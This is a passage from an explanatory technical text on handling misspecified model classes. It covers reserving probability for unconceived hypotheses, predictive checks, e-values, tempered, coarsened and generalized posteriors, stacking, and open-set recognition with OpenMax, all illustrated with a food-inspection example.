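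5. **Write it down.** It records a reserve of 15%, a range of 10% to 20%, the date, the version of the list, the evidence used, and the events that would lead it to reconsider. It can later check how often its reserves of about 15% turned out to be needed.

One objection is that 15% is falsely precise, since nobody at the inspectorate could defend it against 13% or 18%. Shimony advised against giving the catch-all any number. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* tentatively defends a permissive view, on which the evidence allows scientists to be more or less optimistic about missing theories and to hold a vague range instead of a single value.

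The objection is right that the second digit of 15% can't be justified, but that isn't a reason to leave the reserve out. A program that divides all the probability among its stated hypotheses has a reserve of exactly zero, which is more precise than 15% and harder to defend. A range would reflect the uncertainty better, though people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which 20% to 50% of true values fell outside ranges meant to contain 98% of them. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did.

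How precisely the inspectorate needs to estimate the reserve depends on the decision. If it would confirm positive results with a different test whenever the reserve is above 5%, then 10% and 20% lead to the same action, and a more exact figure is unnecessary. If the cutoff is 15%, the recorded number is too imprecise to determine whether to run the second test, and the inspectorate would do better to pay for another search.

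## Checking whether the data have left the model class

The inspectorate chose its reserve of 15% before using the new strips. Results from real inspections should raise or lower that figure, but applying Bayes' rule only to the stated hypotheses cannot change it. The posterior shows only which of the available values are "less bad than the others", as Kruschke (2013) puts it in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*.

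An absolute check compares the data with what a model would ordinarily produce. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give an example from research on American voters. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the survey answers beside the fitted curves showed that the effect of income differed between states, so they allowed it to vary. The new model showed a much wider voting gap between rich and poor in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

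### Predictive checks

*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) explains that a predictive check needs a way to generate imitation data from the model, a real data set, and a diagnostic, which is a number that summarizes a data set. The result is a p-value, the share of imitation data sets whose diagnostic is at least as large as the real data set's. A small p-value means that the model rarely produces anything like the real data.

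The statistician George Box proposed the prior predictive check in 1980. It simulates data from the model before the model is fitted to any observations. The food inspector would pick one of her two kitchens at random, simulate five dishes from it and count the positives. All five dishes would be positive in about one simulation in 6,250.

If the model is right, including its prior, a check that rejects the model when the p-value is 5% or less gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, averaged over the prior. With five dishes, the inspector would reject her model class if three or more tested positive. This happens in 2.9% of all simulations, but in 5.8% of those with a careless kitchen and almost none of those with a careful one.

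Donald Rubin's posterior predictive check, from 1984, fits the model before generating the imitation data, so it uses the real data twice, once to fit the model and once to judge it. Suppose the inspector's class contains only models in which every dish has the same chance of testing positive, and she starts by treating all chances from zero to one as equally likely. Five dishes test negative. She opens a new box of strips, and the next five test positive. Fitted to all ten results, the model puts the chance near one half, and about 59% of its imitation data sets have five or more positives, so it passes. Li and Huggins (2022) explain in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* that the check's p-values tend to stay away from zero and one, so it misses wrong models. In general, its false-alarm rate does not match the stated one.

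Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. The model gives five positives in a row a probability of 1 in 462 when it is fitted to the inspector's five negatives. Moran et al. prove that this holdout check has the stated false-alarm rate in large samples, for a broad class of diagnostics. In one experiment, they fitted 100 coefficients to 50 observations. The model overfitted when the prior barely restrained the coefficients, and the holdout check rejected it but the posterior check did not.

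Splitting the data leaves less for fitting, which can make misfit harder to detect, as *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes. The result also depends on how the data are split. If the inspector had divided her ten dishes at random, each half would probably have held a mixture of results, and the model would have passed.

Whether a check detects a problem also depends on the diagnostic used. If heads and tails strictly alternate for 20 tosses, as in Lindley's example, the number of heads is exactly what one would expect from a fair coin. But the number of switches between heads and tails is 19 out of a possible 19, which a fair coin produces in about one in 524,000 sequences of 20 tosses.

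### Actual and expected surprise

One general-purpose diagnostic is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. In base two, surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A model's entropy is the average surprise of data generated by the model itself. *How consistent is my model with the data?* (Svensson, Zachariah and Schön, 2017) compares the surprise of the actual data with this average.

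| Hypothesis | Expected surprise of five dishes | Actual surprise of five positives |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen takes precautions | 0.4 bits | 33.2 bits |
| Kitchen neglects precautions | 3.6 bits | 11.6 bits |
| Strips contaminated | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The comparison separates data that are merely improbable, like any long sequence of coin tosses, from data that are surprising. Warren Weaver drew this distinction in 1948, as *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) recounts.

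Too little surprise is also a sign of misfit. Svensson and colleagues generated series of 100 observations whose noise had a tenth of the variance that the model assumed. Their check detected the error, while a standard test for patterns in the prediction errors did not. The check is a kind of posterior predictive check, so it lacks a general guarantee, although its p-values were nearly uniform in simulations with a correct model. It also cannot detect some kinds of misfit. Under a fair-coin model, every sequence of 20 tosses has a surprise of exactly 20 bits, which is also the expected surprise, so the check would not flag even strict alternation.

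Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, made this comparison for language models with up to about 70 billion adjustable weights. They measured expected surprise on text that each model generated and actual surprise on text that people wrote. Surprise per step stayed roughly level in the human text but climbed as the generated text grew longer. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models for encyclopedia passages and stories, but it shrank moderately with size for computer code. The models are now old, but the proposed explanation is more general. It is that a model tends to generate worse text after producing a word it saw only once in training, and that in ordinary language, more training data keeps adding such words, which are the singletons that the Good–Turing estimate counts. The gap shows that a trained model differs from the source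 of human text, but it does not show whether other weights could have closed it.

### Betting against the model

A system that repeats an ordinary statistical test after every observation is more likely to raise a false alarm by chance than one that runs it once. People do this too. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted looking at whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

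Their alternative is to bet against the model at the odds it implies. The winnings are an e-value, which Ramdas and Wang (2024) define in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* as a statistic that is never negative and averages at most one if the tested hypothesis is true. The inspector could proceed as follows:

1. She starts with one dollar and chooses a rival forecast. Laplace's rule gives the first positive a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on.
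2. After each dish, she multiplies her money by the rival's probability for the result, divided by the model's. Against the careless kitchen, a first positive gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a first negative gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the kitchen really is careless, the average is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair.
3. She stakes everything again on the next dish. Five positives take her to $2.50, $8.33, $31, $125 and $521.
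4. She plays a separate game against the careful kitchen, where she wins far more, and reports the smaller total, $521. If either hypothesis is true, the reported total cannot exceed her winnings in a fair game.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. The chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most one in 20. If the inspector raises an alarm when she reaches $20, as she does at the third dish, her false-alarm rate is at most 5% under either of her hypotheses, no matter when she stops testing.

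According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), the test's actual false-alarm rate can be well below its limit, for example 3.2% instead of 5%. The threshold is then stricter than necessary, and the test misses some misfit it could have caught. Someone who commits to a maximum number of observations can sometimes use a lower threshold.

The bets also pay only for the kinds of misfit that the rival forecast anticipates. If every fifth dish tested positive, the inspector would have 22 cents left after 20 dishes, because one in five is the rate she expects from a careless kitchen. If she had staked half her dollar on that pattern beforehand, she would have about $11,000. Splitting the stake evenly between two rivals leaves her with at least half of what either would have won alone, so a designer can include several.

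For some very broad classes, no bet of this kind can make money. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally probable. The Good–Turing estimate relies on this assumption. One solution is to hide part of the data from the bettor. Another is to play separate games against different parts of the class and report the worst result.

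### Letting the data move the reserve

An alarm does not determine how large the reserve should now be. Barnard objected that the catch-all has no definite likelihood, but a designer can assign it a stand-in likelihood and use that to update the reserve. Suppose that, under the catch-all, every infection rate from zero to one is equally likely. The number of positives in five dishes is then equally likely to be anything from zero to five, so the probability of five positives is 1/6. The average probability of that result under the inspector's two hypotheses is 0.00016, so the data multiply the odds of the catch-all by about 1,040.

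| Reserve before testing | After five positives | After ten positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 64% |

Data that fit the class shrink the reserve. Ten negatives would reduce it from 1% to about 0.2%. The factor of 1,040 is twice the inspector's betting total, because it compares the stand-in with the average of her hypotheses instead of the better one.

The stand-in covers only a small part of the real catch-all. It assumes a constant rate, so if exactly every fifth dish tested positive, a 1% reserve would fall to about 0.4% after 20 dishes, even though the pattern is clearly outside the class. It also gives no probability to a strip turning an unlisted colour. A reserve of 91% doesn't show whether the cause is contaminated strips or infected mayonnaise. The reserve is a useful signal to look for new hypotheses, but it is not the probability that one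 is needed.

*Updating and Testing Beliefs* (Kriegler, 2007) represents the hypotheses outside the model class by an estimate of how well an accurate model would fit the data. An accurate model's errors would be random noise, so someone who knows the size of that noise can make this estimate without knowing the model. Kriegler initially reserved 5% of the probability for hypotheses outside a class of models in which each value in a series depended only on the one before. In the real series, each value depended on the previous two.

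When the second dependence was strong, ordinary Bayesian learning concentrated probability on a wrong value and badly underestimated how often extreme values would occur. The reserve rose to nearly 100% within 100 observations. When the dependence was moderate, the reserve rose slowly or fluctuated for thousands of observations, depending on the version of the method. When it was slight, the reserve fell to zero, and the ordinary forecasts were good anyway. Kriegler concedes that classical statistics enters this method "through the backdoor", because the designer has to choose a cutoff for how much misfit is acceptable.

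### Checks for neural-network inference

Many scientific models are computer simulations whose likelihoods nobody can calculate. In simulation-based inference, researchers run the simulation many times with different settings and train a neural network to infer the settings from the output. They then give the network real data. If those data differ from all the simulated outputs, the network has to extrapolate, and *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that the resulting posterior can be biased or overconfident.

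The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes two checks that researchers can run before training the inference network. They can see whether summaries of the real data fall within the simulated range, or they can train a separate network to estimate how probable the real data set is among the simulated ones. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) develop the second approach in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*. Their p-value is the share of simulated data sets to which the network assigns a lower probability than it does to the real one, so the method is a prior predictive check with probability as the diagnostic. It tests a whole data set at once, unlike detectors for unknown categories, which test one input at a time.

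They simulated 1,000 epidemics over ten time steps in a population of 100 and tested five models at the 5% level, correcting for multiple tests.

| Model | Share of epidemics in which the check rejected it |
|---|---|
| Recovered people are immune (true model) | 3.6% |
| Risk does not depend on how many are infected | 42.0% |
| Nobody recovers | 41.9% |
| Infection has an incubation period | 35.1% |
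| Immunity wears off | 3.7% |

The check kept false alarms low but missed each wrong model more than half the time. Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would have been worse because it would never have selected the true model. It would have selected the second model in 90% of the trials and the third in the rest.

A generative network, which turns random draws of hidden variables into data such as images, can pass a check despite a false assumption if a later step compensates for it. Dutta and Moran studied systems that first fit a model with a simple distribution for the hidden variables and then learn a better distribution for generating new data. In a test with a simple linear model, the hidden variables formed two clusters, but the model assumed a single bell curve. Data generated from the assumed distribution did not match the overall average of held-out data, but data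 generated from the relearned distribution did.

### Many tests and false alarms

Chatha and colleagues also tested seven models of a 1971 influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha. Seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30. The same arithmetic applies to one model checked on seven features. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but each test then requires stronger evidence. E-values are easier to combine, because their average is an e-value even when the tests depend on each other. With 20 features, a single e-value of 400 brings the average to 20, even if the other 19 are zero.

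After correction, the check rejected none of the seven influenza models at the 5% level. Under one of them, nobody could catch the disease twice, yet 92 of the 284 islanders did. The check used only case counts averaged over three-day windows, which don't record who fell ill. Counting repeat infections would have refuted that model.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms if most models are adequate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a seriously wrong model class, and a check detects 40% of these with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will correctly flag 40 faulty systems, miss the other 60, and raise false alarms for 45 of the remaining 900.

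With enough data, the opposite problem appears, because checks can reject any misspecified model. Realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree, as *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) acknowledges, and Gelman and Shalizi say that a fairly moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model now used in social science. Gelman therefore thinks the purpose of checking is to learn how a model fails, which requires judgment about which failures matter. In their *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi asked how an AI program could assess discrepancies without a "homunculus" inside it, and admitted that they had no settled rule for assessing them either. A designer can at least choose diagnostics that bear on the system's decisions, and set in advance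 how large a discrepancy would change a decision.

### Misfit that has not appeared yet

All these checks can detect misfit only after it has affected the data. Svensson and colleagues simulated a series that could not fall below a floor of −0.3 and checked it against a model with no floor. Between the 80th and 200th observations, the series hardly touched the floor, and the check could not detect the misfit. Around the 250th observation, the series stayed at the floor for a noticeable stretch and the p-value fell to zero. In the epidemic simulations, the check rejected the model with fading immunity about as rarely as it rejected the true model. Chatha and colleagues suggest that if immunity fades slowly enough, the two models produce indistinguishable epidemics.

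More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose the inspectorate's strips work normally in cool weather but always turn positive above 30°C. The hypotheses "the strips always work" and "the strips fail in heat" give every winter result the same probability. Their likelihood ratio is exactly one, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged, and no e-value or predictive check based on these results can distinguish them.

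Good results in winter therefore don't justify shrinking the part of the reserve that covers summer failures. The stand-in likelihood would shrink it anyway, because it treats the reserve as a single hypothesis about a constant rate. The inspectorate can keep a separate reserve for conditions it has not yet met, or heat some strips in a laboratory before summer and test them on food known to be safe.

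## Drawing conclusions from a model class known to be wrong

Even if a check shows that none of the stated hypotheses fits the data, and nobody has a better one to add, the system may still have to produce estimates and forecasts from the class it has. Ordinary Bayesian updating can then assign almost all the probability to a bad hypothesis. Statisticians have developed several methods to reduce this problem.

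### The nearest wrong hypothesis

In a misspecified class, the posterior usually settles on the hypothesis nearest to the truth. The usual measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise per observation from forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the truth:

divergence = average of log (true probability / hypothesis's probability)

The average weights each outcome by how often it really occurs. The divergence is in bits if the logarithms are in base two. It is zero only if the hypothesis matches the truth. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the theorems, which hold under regularity conditions.

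The hypothesis nearest the truth can still be far from it. If the food inspector's strips are contaminated and always turn positive, her careless-kitchen hypothesis is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits per dish, from the truth. The careful-kitchen hypothesis is 6.6 bits away, so she settles on the careless one. More data reduce the influence of a bad prior, but Jewson notes that they generally do not reduce the effect of a misspecified model class.

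The posterior's intervals can also have the wrong width. Suppose a laboratory's software records every strip five times, so that 20 strips fill 100 entries. A model that treats the entries as independent will produce an interval for the infection rate that is less than half as wide as it should be.

### Two wrong coins

*Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) gives the example of a learner that considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and assigns each a prior of one half.

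Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Yet both hypotheses are equally wrong, since each diverges from the fair coin by 0.32 bits per toss. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven in about 37% of sets of 100 tosses.

More tosses usually make the false certainty worse. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for one side is typical, which gives odds of 4^100 to 1. The lead also sometimes changes sides, so the learner can be practically certain of one hypothesis and later of the other.

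Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If the true rate is 60%, the learner eventually settles on 80% because it is closer to the truth. But after 50 tosses, there is still about a 10% chance that the 20% hypothesis fits the data at least as well, which would almost never happen if the true rate were 80%. A learner can therefore need much more data to find the best hypothesis in a misspecified class than in a correct one.

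Here, a designer could solve the problem by including every rate from 20% to 80%. Van Ommen explains that filling the gaps in this way is not enough for more complex classes. Learning as fast as in a correct class generally requires a convex class, one that contains every weighted average of its members, and few practical classes are convex. An equal average of the two coin hypotheses, for example, gives heads a probability of 50%, which is correct although neither hypothesis is.

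### Tempering the likelihood

A tempered posterior gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power, written with the Greek letter eta:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^*η*

The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to one. Statisticians call *η* the learning rate. Setting it to one gives ordinary updating, and setting it to zero leaves the prior unchanged.

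With *η* = 0.1, the million-to-one odds between the two coins become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Ordinary updating would give the same answer if the hypothesized rates were 46.5% and 53.5%, so tempering here treats the hypotheses as more alike than they are. For the laboratory that records each of its 20 strips five times, *η* = 1/5 gives exactly the posterior that ordinary updating would give if each strip were counted once.

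A fixed learning rate only slows the growth of false certainty. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, *η* = 0.1 again gives odds of a million to one. Tempering also does not lead to a better hypothesis in the end. According to *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), tempered and ordinary posteriors accumulate at the same hypotheses if both converge, even in a misspecified class. Tempering helps most when ordinary updating fails to reach the nearest hypothesis with any realistic amount of data.

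### A regression that ordinary updating gets wrong

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) constructed such a problem with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. Each observation had 50 inputs, but only the first four mattered. The learner averaged over 51 models. The smallest used no inputs, and each later model added one input to the one before.

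The only thing wrong with the models was that they all assumed the noise had the same variance everywhere. A fair coin toss decided whether each observation was an "easy" point, with every input and the output exactly zero, or a point whose noise had twice the variance that the best model would assign to the data as a whole. The model with four inputs contained the correct formula for the output and was the closest to the truth.

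Over 30 runs, ordinary updating favored models with far too many inputs and predicted badly and overconfidently, even though the easy points lie exactly on the line that the learner should find. Van Ommen reports that its squared error was about three times the best achievable until there were about 100 observations. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 inputs. Ordinary updating performed excellently with either number of inputs when the data matched the models' assumption about noise.

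The failure arises because an average of hypotheses can be closer to the truth than any one of them, as with the coins. The posterior was a mixture of complex models whose combined forecast was very confident at the easy points, which made up for poor forecasts elsewhere. The guarantee that the combined forecast never does much worse than the best hypothesis still held, and the combined forecast even did better than that hypothesis, although most of the hypotheses in the mixture were bad.

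Grünwald and van Ommen use the term "hypercompression" for cases where the combined forecast predicts better than the nearest model in the class. At about 90 observations, a lead as large as the one observed would have had less than a one in ten trillion chance of occurring if the class and prior had been right, so hypercompression is also evidence of misfit.

Even when the model class is known to be wrong, Van Ommen advises keeping ordinary updating if the system's only aim is to give high probability to the next observation. Ordinary updating fails if the system has to estimate the output or find out which inputs matter.

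### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen repaired the regression with SafeBayes, a method that Grünwald had proposed in 2012 for choosing *η* from the data:

1. List some candidate values. The experiments used 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on, down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each observation, calculate the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
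3. Calculate how surprising the new observation is under each hypothesis, and average these surprises using the tempered posterior as weights.
4. Add up the averages and choose the *η* with the smallest total.

The third step differs from the ordinary way of scoring a Bayesian forecast, which averages the hypotheses' probabilities first and then calculates one surprise. Suppose the two coin hypotheses have equal weight and the coin lands heads. The averaged forecast is 50%, so the ordinary score is 1 bit. SafeBayes instead averages the hypotheses' separate surprises, 0.3 and 2.3 bits, and gets 1.3 bits. Its score is good only if most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict well by themselves. The ordinary score can be good even when the individual hypotheses are bad, and using it to choose *η* gives values close to one, which do not help.

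In the regression with easy points, SafeBayes quickly found the model with four inputs. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error as it did when the model class was correct, which is reasonable since half the points carry little information. When the class was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary updating.

Grünwald and van Ommen call the experiment "very 'evilly chosen'", but the problem can occur in practice. They cite preliminary work by de Heide that found the same pattern in temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

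SafeBayes also has limits. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen explain that their proof that it works requires a bound on how much the hypotheses' probabilities for an observation can differ. The chosen *η* also depends on the order of the data, even when the order is irrelevant. SafeBayes would not fix the two-coin example either. A fair coin is equally surprising on average under both hypotheses, so the expected total surprise is the same for every *η*, and chance determines which *η* is chosen.

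### Allowing for a small distortion

Coarsening, a method from *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015), explicitly assumes that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data, which would follow one of the hypotheses. The learner therefore updates on the fact that the ideal data are close to the observed data, rather than identical to them.

If closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the result is approximately a tempered posterior whose learning rate falls as the number of observations, *n*, grows:

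*η* = 1 / (1 + *n*/*α*)

The data then count as *nη* observations, which is always less than *α*. With *α* = 11, the odds between the two coins are about 4 to 1 after 55 heads in 100 tosses, as before, but only about 1.2 to 1 after 5,050 heads in 10,000.

The designer sets *α* by deciding how much distortion to tolerate. In Miller and Dunson's example, a laboratory wants to know whether a process produces two outcomes equally often. Recording errors might shift the share of one outcome by about two percentage points, which corresponds to an *α* of 1,250. The alternative hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over all other rates, and the two hypotheses have equal priors. After 100,000 trials, the formulas give these results:

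| Observed share | Ordinary probability that the true rate is 50% | Coarsened probability |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 1 in 2 million | 96% |
| 56% | practically zero | 0.4% |

Coarsening ignores the small shift but still detects the large one. It can also keep a mixture model from adding extra groups when its components have slightly the wrong shape. When Miller and Dunson fitted bell curves to data from two skewed groups, the coarsened posterior concentrated on two groups.

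Coarsening discards good evidence if the distortion is smaller than expected. If the process really produces one outcome 51% of the time, the coarsened posterior will never show it. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), which applies the method to economic time series, also stresses how much the results depend on *α*.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Sometimes the nearest hypothesis in the model class gives a poor estimate. Suppose nine thermometers in a cold store read 4°C and a broken one reads 54°C. A model that assumes bell-curve errors of a fixed width gives the average, 9°C, as its estimate, because it treats a reading 50 degrees from the center as extremely improbable. The median, 4°C, is a much better estimate.

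Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, allow the designer to replace surprise with any loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate value fits an observation:

generalized posterior ∝ prior × exp(−*η* × total loss)

Using surprise as the loss gives the tempered posterior, while using the distance between the candidate temperature and each reading centers the posterior on the median reading. The designer has to know which errors matter, but does not need a correct account of how thermometers fail.

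The learning rate *η* now also has to account for the units of measurement. Switching the thermometers from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every distance by 1.8, which narrows the posterior unless *η* changes too.

A generalized posterior may not represent beliefs. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that it is an ordinary posterior only if the loss is the surprise under some proper set of hypotheses, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. Distance meets this condition because it corresponds to errors with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The condition fails for a loss that stops growing beyond a certain distance, so that all distant readings count the same. McAlinn and Takanashi call the result in such cases a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing an estimate at random, so a 90% weight on a range of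 temperatures doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the temperature lies in it.

### Combining forecasts by stacking

A system that only has to forecast can combine several models without deciding which is closest to the truth. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability. In a misspecified class, the weight usually ends up on a single model, so the benefit of averaging disappears.

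Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, instead choose the weights that give the best combined forecast. They leave out each observation in turn, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability each model gives to the missing observation. They then find the non-negative weights, summing to one, for which the combined forecast gives the left-out observations the highest total log probability.

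A fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, but the model class contains only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 80% or that it is 20%. Stacking gives the 80% hypothesis a weight of 58% and the 20% hypothesis a weight of 42%, so the combined forecast for heads is 55%, close to the true 50%. Bayesian model averaging puts almost all the weight on the 80% hypothesis and forecasts 80%.

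Stacking also avoids a problem with vague priors. Yao and colleagues consider a quantity that probably lies between −1 and 1, with a bell-curve prior whose standard deviation is 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 1,000 hardly changes the model's forecasts, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 100. Stacking weights barely change, because they depend on the forecasts.

Stacking requires future observations to resemble past ones, and it can only average the forecasts of the models it is given. If all the inspector's strips test positive, the best it can do is give the careless-kitchen model a weight of one and forecast a 20% chance of a positive on each strip. Yao and colleagues would prefer to build a larger model that includes the separate ones as special cases, and they offer stacking for when that is too difficult.

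*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies stacking to statistical models that a language model generates from plain-language descriptions. Stacking suits this setting because no one can expect the generated models to include the true one.

### Choosing a method and a learning rate

Jewson points out that a better model would remove many of these problems, so improving the model class comes first if that is practical. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the designer knows and what the system has to do.

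| Method | What it assumes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempering, with SafeBayes or another rule for *η* | The nearest hypothesis would be useful if the learner could find it | Ordinary updating is overconfident or drifts toward needlessly complex models |
| Coarsening | The data are a slightly distorted version of what some hypothesis predicts, and the designer can say how slightly | A large data set threatens to overturn a simple, useful model because of small flaws |
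| Generalized Bayes with a chosen loss | The designer knows which errors matter | The system has to estimate a particular quantity, and modelling everything else is too hard |
| Stacking | Future observations will resemble past ones | The system has several models and only has to forecast |

All of these except stacking need a learning rate or a tolerance, and there is no agreed way to set *η*. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that some of the available rules are designed for accurate prediction, and others for intervals that contain the true value as often as they should.

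Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the learning rate *η* that, in an important special case, never gives a higher value than an established rule. The resulting intervals are at least as wide, so they are less likely to miss the true value. Another recent proposal was to choose *η* with a posterior predictive check, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a standard linear model with bell-curve noise, the check's p-value cannot distinguish one learning rate from another. It also cites a related finding that tempering does not affect posterior predictions in large samples.

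A single learning rate *η* may not suit every quantity in a model. If the laboratory records each strip five times but each temperature only once, *η* = 1/5 corrects the interval for the infection rate but makes the temperature interval too wide. Jewson describes alternatives that adjust the uncertainty of each quantity separately.

### The reserve is still a separate question

None of these methods gives the probability that the class is wrong. With *η* = 0.1, the inspector's five positive dishes would give her odds of about 4.5 to 1 against the kitchen instead of 3.2 million to 1. She would be less likely to close the restaurant by mistake, but she would still assign zero probability to the strips being contaminated.

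She could add a catch-all hypothesis, but a generalized posterior does not provide what she needs to update its probability. Ordinary updating compares the catch-all's likelihood with the average likelihood of the stated hypotheses. McAlinn and Takanashi show that a chosen loss has no equivalent of that average. Adding one to every hypothesis's loss leaves the posterior unchanged, but with *η* = 1 it divides the average computed from the losses by about 2.7. The odds between the class and the catch-all would therefore depend on an arbitrary constant.

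The learning rate that SafeBayes selects is a useful warning, but it does not measure how much probability to reserve for hypotheses outside the model class. Grünwald and van Ommen say that a rate substantially different from one means the model cannot be right as it is. This reading needs more caution, because in their own experiments SafeBayes selected about 0.4 in one regression where the class was wrong, but usually 1/2 or 1/4 in another where both the class and the prior were right. A designer who sees a low rate should run predictive checks before deciding whether to increase the reserve.

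## Recognizing inputs from unknown categories

Predictive checks and tempered posteriors apply to a whole dataset, but many systems have to classify inputs one at a time, and any input may belong to a category the system has no label for. Open-set recognition is the task of labeling inputs from known categories and rejecting the rest. Much of the research is published under the name of a closely related task, out-of-distribution detection.

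Suppose the inspectorate puts cameras in restaurant kitchens at night, and a neural network labels each animal in the pictures as a mouse, a cockroach or a fly. If a gecko walks past, none of the three labels is correct.

### Why a standard classifier cannot answer "none of these"

For each picture, the network calculates one score per label, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

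probability of a label = e^(logit of that label) / sum of e^(logit) over all labels

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of the known labels add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". If the gecko's logits are 4 for mouse, 2 for cockroach and 0 for fly, mouse gets a probability of 87%.

Softmax also discards information that could have revealed the problem, because it depends only on the differences between logits. A clear picture of a mouse with logits of 14, 12 and 10 therefore gets the same 87%. The rescaling step in Bayes' rule hid the food inspector's problem in the same way.

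Some simple detector scores, such as the largest logit and the energy score, keep the overall level of the logits. The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, usually with a minus sign.

| Score | Mouse (logits 14, 12, 10) | Gecko (logits 4, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 87% | 87% |
| Largest logit | 14 | 4 |
| Energy score, without the minus sign | 14.1 | 4.1 |

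A system can abstain whenever the score falls below a threshold. One such score, the largest softmax probability, works when the network splits its probability among several labels for an unknown input. It misses the gecko, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it remains competitive on standard tests.

### OpenMax and the distance from known examples

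The designer could add an "other" label and train it on pictures of geckos, moths and cleaning cloths. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, accept this for unknowns that the designer can anticipate, but point out that nobody can collect examples of every other unknown. They wanted a network to reject inputs too far from what it has learned. Walter Scheirer and colleagues had earlier defined open-space risk as the risk of giving a known label to something far from all the known examples. Softmax does not limit this risk, because raising the top logit always raises that label's probability, however strange the input.

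Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) counts it as the first open-set classifier for deep networks that did not need examples of unknown inputs in training. The preparation has two steps:

1. For each label, take the training pictures that the network labels correctly and average their logits. The result is the center of that class.
2. Measure how far each of these pictures lies from the center, and fit a curve to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in the experiments). The curve, a Weibull distribution, estimates the probability that a new input at a given distance is an outlier.

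OpenMax then handles each new input as follows:

3. Calculate the logits and their distance from the centers of the highest-ranked labels (the top ten, in the experiments).
4. Reduce each of these logits by a fraction that grows with the outlier probability. Labels lower in the ranking lose a smaller fraction.
5. Add up the amounts removed and make the total the logit of an extra label, "unknown".
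6. Apply softmax to all the labels, including "unknown". Reject the input if "unknown" comes out highest, or if the highest probability is below a chosen minimum.

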